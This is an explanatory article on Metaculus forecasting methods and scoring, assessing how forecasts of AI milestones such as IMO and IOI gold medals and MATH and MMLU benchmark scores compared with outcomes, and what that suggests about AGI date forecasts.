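# How Metaculus forecasts of AI milestones turned out, and what that says about its AGI dates

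## How Metaculus forecasts are made, resolved and scored

Metaculus is a public website where people forecast future events by putting probabilities on them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it, and it now scores thousands of forecasters on questions about science, technology, health, geopolitics and artificial intelligence (AI). *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus' short account of its method, lists its question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) among the site's most-cited. AGI is, loosely, a machine that can do the same general reasoning and problem-solving as a human. It hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say how accurate the forecast dates for it are. But Metaculus users have also forecast nearer milestones, such as when an AI would win a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, or how high the best score on a test would be by a given day,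 and many of those questions now have answers. If forecasters regularly expected milestones later than they happened, that is some reason to suspect that the AGI dates are too late as well. The strength of that reason depends on how the forecasts are made and scored.

### From many forecasts to one

Anyone can open an account and forecast. Forecasters don't stake money, unlike traders on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, who buy and sell shares in an outcome. Metaculus users compete for places on yearly leaderboards, for medals and sometimes for cash prizes, and the site says many forecast for fun and because they want to be right. For certain projects, Metaculus employs Pro Forecasters with strong records. On ordinary public questions, though, it treats a machine-learning researcher's forecast the same as a layperson's. The public aggregate excludes bots' forecasts.

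That figure is the community prediction, the median of users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. If three people answer a yes-or-no question with 20% in January, 30% in March and 60% in June, the plain median is 30%. With illustrative weights of 1, 2 and 4, the total weight is 7, and adding the weights up from the lowest forecast passes half of that only at the June forecast, so the weighted median is 60%. With hundreds of forecasters the jumps are much smaller, and one extreme forecast barely moves the median. The weighting keeps the prediction current, but it also means that the median can shift either because people changed their minds or because different people took part, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. Metaculus also withdraws old predictions automatically, under rules it updated in June 2025. When a question first opens, the site hides the community prediction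 for a while so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later ones.

When the answer is a number or a date, each forecaster submits a probability distribution, so the aggregate is also a distribution. Metaculus displays its median and its quartiles, with a quarter of the probability below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper one. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,499 forecasters, a median of 4 April 2030, and quartiles of 10 October 2026 and 18 April 2038, with 1.7% of the probability beyond the end of 2199. The median has moved since. Quoting only "April 2030" omits that the middle half of the probability covered eleven and a half years and that another quarter lay later still.

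Older studies often report a second aggregate, the Metaculus prediction, which Metaculus retired in November 2024. It weighted forecasters by their past performance and then made the result more extreme, say by moving 75% to 82%, to correct for biases in human judgement. Across the whole site, it was only slightly more accurate than the community prediction. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives average Brier scores of 0.122 for the Metaculus prediction and 0.127 for the community prediction, where lower is better.

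### Questions and their resolution

A binary question asks whether something will happen, a numeric question asks how large some value will be, and a date question asks when something will happen. Numeric and date questions have a range that the question's author sets in advance. Many older questions have closed bounds, so forecasters could not put any probability outside the range. Open bounds allow this, and the result may then fall outside the range. For example, a question about annual US core inflation in 2021 resolved as "above 6.5" because 6.5% was the top of its range. In a fast-moving field, a low upper bound can cut off the outcomes that would show a cautious forecast was too low.

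Resolution is the official settling of a question, and only Metaculus administrators can do it. They follow the resolution criteria, the rules in the question's text, which override the accompanying background paragraphs if the two conflict. For some questions the site appoints a Resolution Council, a person or small group whose ruling decides the outcome. Administrators can also resolve a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, or annul it when the facts are clear but the question was badly written. A question on when a fusion reactor would reach ignition failed because its author had not defined "ignition". Ambiguous and annulled questions are not scored, so they don't count in any track record.

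Scoring requires strict resolution rules, but under those rules an AI milestone may count earlier or later than most observers would say it was reached. Forecasters therefore have to predict both how the technology will progress and whether a laboratory will run the specified test, publish the result in time and meet every condition.

### Brier score, log score and CRPS

Metaculus (2023) published *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, a study of the site's AI questions, and its authors, Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred of Metaculus, set out the standard formulas for measuring error. For a binary question they use the Brier score,

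$$B = (p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. Zero is perfect, and a person who says 50% every time gets exactly 0.25. Guessing probabilities at random gives 0.33 on average.

The score is "proper", which means that forecasters minimize their expected error by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects an average error of 0.16 from forecasting 80%. Forecasting 99% instead raises the expected error to about 0.20, because the occasional miss adds much more error.

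Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.16 on questions where the right probability is 80%, and 0.25 where it is 50%. A mediocre score can therefore come from bad forecasting or from hard questions, so comparing scores across different sets of questions reveals little about forecasting skill.

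Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* bases the scores of individual users on a different rule, the log score. For a binary question it is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

$$L = \ln p.$$

A forecast that puts 80% on the right answer gets a log score of −0.22, and one that puts 20% on it gets −1.61. Higher is better. The log score heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecast is right and loses a further 2.3 if it is wrong. Metaculus then rescales the log score into a Baseline score, on which a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one 100, and a Peer score, which compares each user with everyone else on the same question. Peer scores can't be used to find a bias that all users share, because they add up to zero even when everyone is wrong.

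For a number or date the log score uses the probability density $f$, the height of the forecast curve, at the true value $x^*$:

$$L = \ln f(x^*).$$

The CRPS (continuous ranked probability score) takes in the whole curve. Rescale the question's range to run from 0 to 1, and let $F(x)$ be the probability that the forecast puts at or below $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int_0^1 \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x^* \le x\}\right)^2 dx,$$

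where the term in braces is 1 once $x$ has reached the true value and 0 before. It amounts to asking "will the result be at or below $x$?" for every possible $x$ and averaging the Brier scores. Lower is better.

For example, a forecaster predicting the best AI score on a test marked from 0 to 100 might spread all the probability evenly between 40 and 60. When the range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the density is 5 in that interval and 0.01 elsewhere, because Metaculus adds a floor of 0.01 to every forecast to prevent infinitely bad scores.

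| Actual result | Log score | CRPS | CRPS of a flat forecast over 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 0.017 | 0.083 |
| 70 | −4.6 | 0.167 | 0.123 |
| 90 | −4.6 | 0.367 | 0.243 |

At 70 and 90, the forecaster would have scored better with a forecast that expressed total ignorance. The log score is the same for both misses because it depends only on the height of the curve at the true value, while the CRPS grows as the result gets further away. Neither rule is the right one in general, and switching between them can change which of two forecasts scores better. One of the 2023 study's authors told a reader in the comments that rules like the log score have the more appealing theory but probably add noise in practice, and that the log score penalizes overconfidence more harshly.

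### Which way the error runs

All three scores measure the size of an error but not its direction, so a forecast that underestimated AI progress can score the same as one that overestimated it. The outcome percentile shows the direction. It is the share of the forecast's probability that lay below the actual value, or $F(x^*)$ in the notation above.

A date forecast for an AI achievement might put 25% of its probability before the end of 2026, 50% before the end of 2028 and 75% before the end of 2032. If the achievement comes at the end of 2026, the outcome percentile is 0.25, and the forecast underestimated progress because the achievement came sooner than the median. On a question about a test score, an underestimate of progress shows up as a high percentile instead, because the result is far above the median.

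One such result is almost no evidence of bias, since an unbiased forecaster's results land at 0.25 or below a quarter of the time. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose ten test-score questions come out at 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.78, 0.81, 0.88, 0.90, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99. Their average is 0.81 rather than about 0.5, and if the results are independent, the chance of all ten falling above the median is about one in a thousand. But they may not be independent, because a single new training method can raise the scores on all ten tests at once, making the ten results closer to one or two. Percentiles that cluster near both 0 and 1 suggest overconfidence, meaning that the forecasts were too narrow but did not lean high or low.

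Counting only the date questions that have resolved makes forecasts look too late even when they were not. A question with a median of 2040 can have resolved by 2026 only if the event came early, while questions about events that have not happened are still open and have no percentile. A fairer test includes the open questions. For example, if forecasters gave each of twenty events a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2026, about five should have happened by then. Questions that ask for a score on a fixed date avoid the problem because they resolve whatever the result.

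### Lead time

Lead time, the gap between a forecast and the outcome it is about, greatly affects how accurate a question looks. Suppose a binary question about an AI milestone opens in January 2024 and closes at the end of December 2025. The community prediction is 15% throughout 2024, 40% from January to November 2025, and 97% in December, after a laboratory announces a preliminary result. If the question resolves yes, the Brier score is 0.72 for 2024, 0.36 for the next eleven months and 0.001 for December 2025.

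Judged only by its forecast at closing, the crowd looks almost perfect. The usual remedy, which Mühlbacher and his co-authors used, is a time-weighted average, in which each forecast is weighted by how long it stood. That gives a score of 0.53 here, much worse than a constant forecast of 50% would get. But the average also depends on how long the question stays open. If this one had stayed open for six more months at 97%, the score would have improved to 0.42, even though nobody had seen the milestone coming any earlier.

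When a question resolves before its scheduled close, Metaculus counts the remaining time as zero in a user's average score. Otherwise users could gain points by giving high probabilities early in "before 2030" questions, which can resolve yes at any moment but no only at the end. Metaculus also calculates spot scores, which rate only the forecast standing at one moment, normally when the community prediction first becomes visible. The older of the two main AGI questions, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 18 January 2020, and its spot-scoring time is two days later. Early forecasts like this are the ones whose record matters for AGI, which may be years away. Forecasts made a month or a day before a milestone mostly measure how closely people follow the news, so they have to be judged separately.

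### The two AGI questions

The "weakly general AI" question was first posted on Metaculus as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It requires a single unified system that can meet four criteria: pass a Turing test (imitating a human in conversation) at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award; score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with pronouns that take common sense to interpret; reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam; and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The "first general AI system" question has stricter requirements. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* gives the March 2026 wording, under which the system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images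 and audio, assemble a complicated model car through a robot, and average 90% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It must also solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market that copied an older version of the Metaculus text. That version also required at least 75% in every MMLU subject, so the requirements have become slightly easier. The question can also be settled without a demonstration, by a credible statement from the developers or a majority vote of its author and two AI experts. Each AGI question will have only one outcome, perhaps years from now, which isn't enough to tell whether a wrong forecast was biased or unlucky. Milestone questions provide many outcomes under the same system of written rules, and some bear directly on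 the AGI criteria. Metaculus users were already forecasting future top scores on MMLU in 2021, for example.

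## Gold medals at the mathematics and informatics olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write proofs for three problems. Graders award up to 7 points per problem, so a perfect score is 42, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. The number of problems a contestant must solve to win gold depends on how the others do. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, four full solutions were enough in three of the ten contests before 2025, and five were needed in the other seven.

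AI researchers adopted the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) as a target. Daniel Selsam, then at Microsoft Research, helped found the IMO Grand Challenge, which aims to train an AI system that wins gold, according to Quanta Magazine. Metaculus users have forecast a version of that milestone since 2021 and a similar one for programming since 2022.

### The odds in 2021

Metaculus question 6728, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, opened on 8 March 2021 and can run until 2100. It resolves on the date when an AI system earns the equivalent of a gold medal on an International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) test. The test must be the most recent one at the time, so that developers can't train a system on an old contest's published solutions and then claim a medal for it. The system must also be open source, so that outsiders can run it and check the claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an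 AI safety researcher, read the rules as requiring developers to release the system before the first day of the contest.

In November 2021 the community prediction gave about an 8% chance of such a gold by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Someone quoted those figures to Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, while the two were looking for a concrete forecast they disagreed on. Christiano expected AI progress to follow fairly smooth trends, whereas Yudkowsky thought theorem proving might well advance in sudden jumps. Christiano's initial estimates were about 1% for a gold by 2024 and under 4% by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky doubled the Metaculus figure, to at least 16%. He also dropped the open-source condition, which he called a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and forecast only whether the capability would exist.

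Christiano then went through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020, imagining a very impressive automated theorem prover. He could picture it winning gold in two. Four more looked tough but possible, and the other four unlikely. He had underestimated how often a contestant can miss two problems and still win gold, and he raised his estimate to 8%.

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives the final odds in a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold within the time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it over 16%. Christiano also gave under 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years, and maybe 20% to an AI winning bronze or silver.

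The stake was reputation rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of "epistemic credit", which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two forecasts:

$$\log_2 \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1.$$

If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain $\log_2(0.92/0.84)$, or about an eighth of a bit. The possible gains are lopsided because both men thought gold unlikely, so a failure to win it would do little to show whose forecast was better. Christiano added that neither had thought very carefully about the question, and that observers could reasonably leave their views mostly unchanged by the result.

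An AI won gold in 2025, so Yudkowsky won the bet, although he had also thought it unlikely. His 16% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's 8% gets 0.85, both much worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Still, this was only one event, and events with a 16% chance happen about one time in six.

The bet is more useful as a check on the Metaculus median. A median of 2039 for an *open-source* gold could have come from people who expected the capability in the 2020s but thought the laboratories would not release the models. Christiano and Yudkowsky had dropped the open-source condition, and Christiano still ended at the same 8%, so at least one well-informed person doubted the capability itself. Under Christiano's post, however, one commenter gave 30%, and another guessed that most people working in deep learning would give more than 16%.

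### The results of July 2025

By October 2024, the median of 281 forecasters on Metaculus had moved up to July 2026, with quartiles of March 2025 and October 2028. That is a shift of about thirteen years in three years or less. Medians for 2022 and 2023 are missing, so it is unclear how much of the shift came early enough to count as foresight.

Some of it may have been a response to news. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six IMO problems between them, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems by hand into a formal mathematical language, and some solutions took up to three days. Still, anyone forecasting in October 2024 already knew that an AI could do silver-level work, and had only to estimate how long the remaining progress would take.

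On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental large language model (LLM), a system trained mainly on text, had scored 35 of 42 points at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for gold. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score. Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a roundup of the two results. The programmer Simon Willison thought Google's result much more impressive than its silver the year before, because a single model had achieved it within the allotted time and nobody had to translate the problems first.

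Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI published odds of 70% that AlphaProof would win gold and 60% that at least one LLM would solve three problems. It gave only a 5% chance that an LLM would either produce a qualitatively creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, usually the hardest on each day. Within weeks, both laboratories' LLMs had solved five of the six problems, so each must have solved at least one of those two.

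On Manifold, where traders had been betting on the Christiano and Yudkowsky odds, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% a few days before the results. That is a reasonable measure of how uncertain the outcome still looked. The later jump to 93% was just a reaction to OpenAI's announcement. The market eventually resolved yes, with Christiano confirming.

Christiano's other forecast held up. The problem both systems missed in 2025 was problem 6, the hardest by his definition. AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, but his definition made problem 3 the hardest in years when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof failed on problem 3.

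Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the contest was a poor test of how much AI had improved between the silver and the gold. The five problems that the LLMs solved were no harder than problems that AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that a system had solved. Five was just enough for gold. If one more of the six had been difficult, the same models would probably have missed it, and the forecasters of 2024 would have looked a year more accurate. A medal date is a fairly noisy measure of capability, and because the contest is held only once a year, a little luck can move the date by twelve months.

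### Open source and public access

The July 2025 results did not settle the Metaculus question, because neither laboratory had released its model. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that OpenAI did not plan to release anything at that level for several months. In November 2025 the question was still open, with 297 forecasters, a median forecast of 28 August 2026, and quartiles of July 2025 and March 2028.

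The median was about a month later than in October 2024, having moved around within 2026 in between. It stood at 15 August 2026 on Metaculus, with 296 forecasters. The small move later is understandable because the 2025 contest was over and the next chance for a system released in advance would normally be July 2026, though a forecaster who took the title literally might have expected the year's biggest piece of relevant news to bring the date forward. The lower quartile is harder to defend. By November 2025, a quarter of the probability was on dates up to July 2025, which had already passed. Some forecasters may have expected an administrator to backdate a resolution, but it is more likely that at least some had not returned to update their forecasts.

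Before the 2025 contest, a commenter on another Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, contrasted odds of about 70% for any AI with about 30% on real-money markets, and thought the real-money markets probably required the AI to be open source. If that explains the gap, the open-source condition more than halved the probability.

DeepSeek-Math-V2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reached gold level on the 2025 problems, according to a comment on Manifold's *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score*. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. But DeepSeek released it after the contest, so on Yudkowsky's reading of the rules it came too late to count for 2025.

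The IMO of July 2026, in Shanghai, offered a better chance. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores of 42, which only seven of the 666 human contestants matched. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), carrying an AFP report, says that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and that Xiaohongshu sent its solutions to the organizers for grading. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, identifies the Xiaohongshu model as dots-note-3.0. A perfect score is well above the gold threshold, but it counts for question 6728 only if the developer had opened the model to the public.

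Two unofficial tests bear on that more directly:

- Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, ran four models on the 2026 problems and announced that all four scored 42. One was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.
- Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, had graders mark the proofs of eight models without knowing which model had written which. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above that year's cutoff for gold, at a cost of 12 cents.

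Neither test was officially graded by the organizers, and a stricter marker could erase a one-point margin. Together, though, the tests make it likely that open-weight models could do gold-level work by the summer of 2026. It is not known whether Metaculus has resolved the question since November 2025. An administrator would have to decide whether open weights meet the "open source" requirement, whether the developer released them in time, and whether private grading is good enough. If the date is July 2026, the median forecast from October 2024 was almost exactly right, and the median from 2021 was about thirteen years too late.

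A newer Metaculus question, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (number 26754), relaxes the condition. By March 2025 its median was 21 November 2025, with quartiles of 21 June 2025 and 25 August 2026. Only 15 people had forecast, so a few individuals could move the median a long way. A Manifold market with nearly the same title, *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026*, accepts any model the public can query, with or without open weights, as long as it finishes within the nine hours students get. Metaculus' rules may differ in detail.

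The experimental models of July 2025 failed this test as well. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), another Manifold market, resolved no on 29 July 2025, ten days after OpenAI's announcement. The same two results therefore led to a yes on the Christiano and Yudkowsky market, a no on this one, and no resolution on question 6728. By November 2025 the Metaculus median for a publicly available LLM had slipped eight months, to 24 July 2026, just after the next contest, and the interquartile range had narrowed to between 16 May and 15 December 2026. The number of forecasters was still small, at 28, but their lower quartile was still in the future, unlike that of the larger group on question 6728.

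### The programming medal

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the corresponding school contest in programming. Metaculus opened question 12467, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, on 13 September 2022. Earlier that year, DeepMind had claimed that its AlphaCode system was about as good as the median human in programming competitions, well below the level of a gold medallist.

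*Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, a Manifold market tied to the Metaculus question, requires the AI to work under the same time limits and submission rules as the students, without searching the internet. Its developers must not have trained it on the problems, and the contest must be the most recent IOI. A commenter on Manifold pointed out that a laboratory can therefore finish a new model months after a contest and still test it on those problems, as long as the next IOI hasn't taken place.

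The question almost certainly resolved that way. On 3 February 2025, OpenAI researchers submitted a paper reporting that o3, one of the company's general-purpose reasoning models, had reached gold level on the 2024 IOI. Metaculus gives the same day as the resolution date. The rules of the mathematics question would have disqualified o3 because OpenAI had not published its weights.

Forecasters had expected the result much later. By December 2024, when 40 people had forecast, the median was 25 February 2026, with quartiles of 26 March 2025 and 4 October 2027. The last median before resolution, from 42 people, was 28 November 2025, and the lower quartile had moved to 1 March 2025. The result came nearly thirteen months before the December median and nearly ten months before the final one. It was also earlier than the lower quartile both times, so the outcome percentile was below 0.25.

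An error of a year is fairly small for a question that could have stayed open until 2079. But the December forecast came at most a few months before the result and missed by far more than that. The medians from 2022 and 2023, which would be more useful for judging long-range foresight, are missing here too.

Metaculus lists a community Baseline score of 4.2 for this question, where a forecast spread evenly over the whole range would earn about 0. The low score may reflect how early the question closed, after 2.4 of its planned 57 years (about 4%). If Metaculus counts the remaining years as zero for the community, as it does for individual users, the score averaged roughly 100 while the question was open. The crowd did far better than an even spread to 2079, which is a low standard, but still expected the result too late.

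OpenAI repeated the result in a live contest in August 2025, when its system entered the online track of that year's IOI with the students' five-hour time limit and cap of 50 submissions. It placed behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*. By 2026, two of the forty models tested by Vals AI, a model-evaluation company, had solved every problem from the latest IOI.

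### Capability errors and delays from the rules

The rules could make the mathematics question resolve later and the programming question resolve earlier. A laboratory could reach gold level in mathematics but leave that question open by keeping its model private, whereas it could resolve the programming question without waiting for a contest. To see how much of each error the rules explain, one can compare the median forecast with the date when any AI first reached gold level, and then with the date that counts under the question's rules.

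| Question | Date of forecast | Median | Compared with first gold-level result by any AI | Compared with date under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source IMO gold | November 2021 | 2039 | about 14 years late | about 13 years late* |
| Open-source IMO gold | by October 2024 | July 2026 | 1 year late | on time* |
| Publicly available LLM, IMO gold | by March 2025 | November 2025 | 4 months late | 8 months early* |
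| IOI gold | by December 2024 | February 2026 | 13 months late | 13 months late |
| IOI gold | shortly before resolution | November 2025 | 10 months late | 10 months late |

*If Metaculus accepts a result from July 2026.

The open-release condition added perhaps a year to the true date, while the 2021 median was off by more than a decade, so the actual delay explains very little of the error. Forecasters may have expected a much longer gap between a private gold and an open one, and this comparison can't rule out that part of their error was about how laboratories and open developers would behave. But in 2021 Metaculus users gave only about an 8% chance of a gold in 2025 or earlier, and Christiano, whose forecast didn't require the model to be released, gave no higher a chance. The simplest reading is that both underestimated progress in mathematical reasoning.

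By late 2024, the error on the open-source question had shrunk to about one year. That is no longer than the delay caused by the question's condition, so whether the forecast was too late depends on which date one compares it with. On the question about publicly available models, forecasters overestimated progress under the question's rules, although the capability arrived before their median date. Their mistake was to expect the laboratories to release a gold-level model sooner, but counting only official resolutions would make them look too optimistic about AI.

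The programming result depends less on the rules. If Metaculus had accepted only a performance during a live contest, the date would have been August 2025 instead of February, and the median forecast from December 2024 would still have been too late, by about six months rather than thirteen.

The two olympiads also provide less evidence than they appear to. The strongest model in OpenAI's 2025 programming entry was the same one that had won gold in mathematics a few weeks earlier. OpenAI credited both o3's programming result and the mathematics gold to general-purpose reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) rather than to contest-specific techniques. A forecaster who failed to anticipate how well that method would work on hard reasoning problems was bound to forecast both results too late. The IOI question is also the only one of the three Metaculus questions known to have resolved,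 partly because its result came early.

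## Test scores on MATH and MMLU

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score AI systems. Unlike the olympiad questions, a question about the best score by a given day resolves even if progress is slow, so it can show that forecasters expected too much progress as easily as too little. People have forecast the best scores on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, since 2021.

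### What the two tests contain

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, sorted into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. One algebra problem, rated 4 out of 5, asks where the line parallel to $y = 4x + 6$ that passes through (5, 10) crosses the vertical axis. A program checks only whether the system's final answer matches the correct one, here −10, so a system can get credit despite a faulty argument that an olympiad grader would mark down. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped create the dataset, reported that a PhD student solved about 75% of the problems and an IMO gold medallist about 90%. In 2021 the best AI system solved 6.9%.

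MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. Scores on it had risen more steadily. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 43.9% in 2020 without training specific to the test, DeepMind's Gopher got 60.0% in December 2021, and its successor Chinchilla got 67.5% the following March.

### The Hypermind forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June every year from 2022 to 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. For MATH they expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 forecast was startlingly high and wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%.

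The best MATH score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%, roughly the level expected for 2025. On MMLU the forecasters expected 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Steinhardt said in his talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022) that MATH progress had been much faster than predicted. On the other two benchmarks, video recognition improved somewhat faster than forecasters expected, and recognition of images altered to fool the system improved somewhat more slowly.

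The platform may have been part of the problem. On some questions Hypermind limited how wide a distribution could be, so forecasters couldn't express as much uncertainty as they felt. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but that the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, on a platform without such limits. Their forecast was for 2026, but the 50.3% reached four years earlier was already at about its 75th percentile.

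Machine-learning researchers might not have done better than the forecasters. Steinhardt, who had expected less progress than the forecasters did, suspected that most of his colleagues expected even less, but he had no recorded forecasts from them to check this against. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

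### What Minerva changed

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). Google researchers built it by further training PaLM, a general-purpose model, on scientific papers and on web pages with mathematical notation. They kept the formulas, which earlier data collectors had often stripped out when cleaning up web pages. Minerva wrote out its solutions step by step, without a calculator or other tools.

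For the highest score, the researchers had the largest model solve each problem 64 times and took the most common final answer. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually only one right answer. If the model reaches the right answer in 20 of the 64 attempts and scatters the other 44 over a dozen wrong answers, the right answer is still the most common, even though more than two-thirds of the attempts were wrong.

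Lewkowycz and colleagues ran three sizes of model, so the contributions can be separated:

| Parameters | PaLM, one attempt | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Making PaLM more than sixty times larger added about 7 points. Training the largest version on technical text added 25 more, and majority voting added another 17. Even the smallest Minerva beat the Hypermind forecast with a single attempt at each problem. A forecaster who looked only at how scores had grown with model size would have missed most of the gain. The work on majority voting that Lewkowycz and colleagues drew on dates from 2022, after the Hypermind contest had stopped taking new forecasts for that year.

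The size of the miss was also partly luck. Google released the result on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for, and Steinhardt was told that this was a coincidence. Lewkowycz and colleagues list 6.9% as the best score published before theirs. If Google had waited a day, the official result might have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. They would still have underestimated what existing systems could do, because Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested OpenAI's davinci-002, which was already public, and it scored 19.1%, a figure nobody had published before.

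### Forecasts for June 2023

On 4 July 2022, four days after Minerva's results came out, Metaculus opened its own versions of the two questions, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022). Its users therefore never had to forecast the jump to 50.3% on MATH, and they had just seen that forecasts of progress could be too low.

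Two weeks later, Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) gave his own forecasts alongside those from Metaculus. It describes a one-hour exercise with his research group. Extending the recent trend on MATH, about 2.9 points a month, gave 85% by June 2023. He expected progress to slow to perhaps 60% of that rate, as it often does after a first big jump, which gave 71%. He got the same figure by considering possible improvements, including a better way than voting to choose among the model's answers, more training data and a better-trained base model. He also allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress. He then raised his median to 73% because the Metaculus median was 74%. That is partly why the two forecasts are close, so they shouldn't count as independent successes.

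For MMLU he noticed that two existing models were good at different things. Chinchilla held the overall record, but Minerva was 20 points better on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test. Combining their strengths would add

$$(75.0 - 54.9) \times \frac{19}{57} = 6.7$$

points and bring the record to 74.2% without any new idea. The Hypermind median for June 2023 was only 72.5%, which he called too low at the time. A model called Flan-PaLM passed it that October with 75.2%.

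| Forecast for 30 June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median, July 2022 | 74% | about 83% |
| Metaculus median, later | 76.3% | 86.6% |
| Metaculus quartiles, later | 70.7% and 79.5% | 85.6% and 87.9% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The July 2022 MMLU figure for Metaculus comes from a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, and it fits Steinhardt's remark that his own forecast was very similar.

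The later figures are the ones Metaculus displays with the MATH and MMLU results. They are undated, but they can't be from July 2022, because the MATH median is higher, the MATH upper quartile has dropped from 83% to 79.5%, and the MMLU median has risen by more than three points. They are most likely the distributions that stood when forecasting for June 2023 ended.

The date of the forecasts matters most for MMLU, where the June median of 86.6% looks very accurate against a result of 86.4%. The result was GPT-4's score, which OpenAI had published in March 2023, so by June forecasters only had to guess whether anyone would beat a known record in the remaining weeks. They still put a quarter of the probability at or below 85.6%, even though a record can't fall. Some of them had probably not returned to update their forecasts, as on the olympiad question.

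The July 2022 forecast was made more than eleven months ahead, so it is a better test of foresight, and it did well. The median was about 3 points too low for MMLU and about 4 points too high for MATH. The results fell at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MMLU and the 41st for MATH, both well inside his range. The Metaculus distributions were similar. Unlike the 2021 forecasts, these show no clear bias in either direction.

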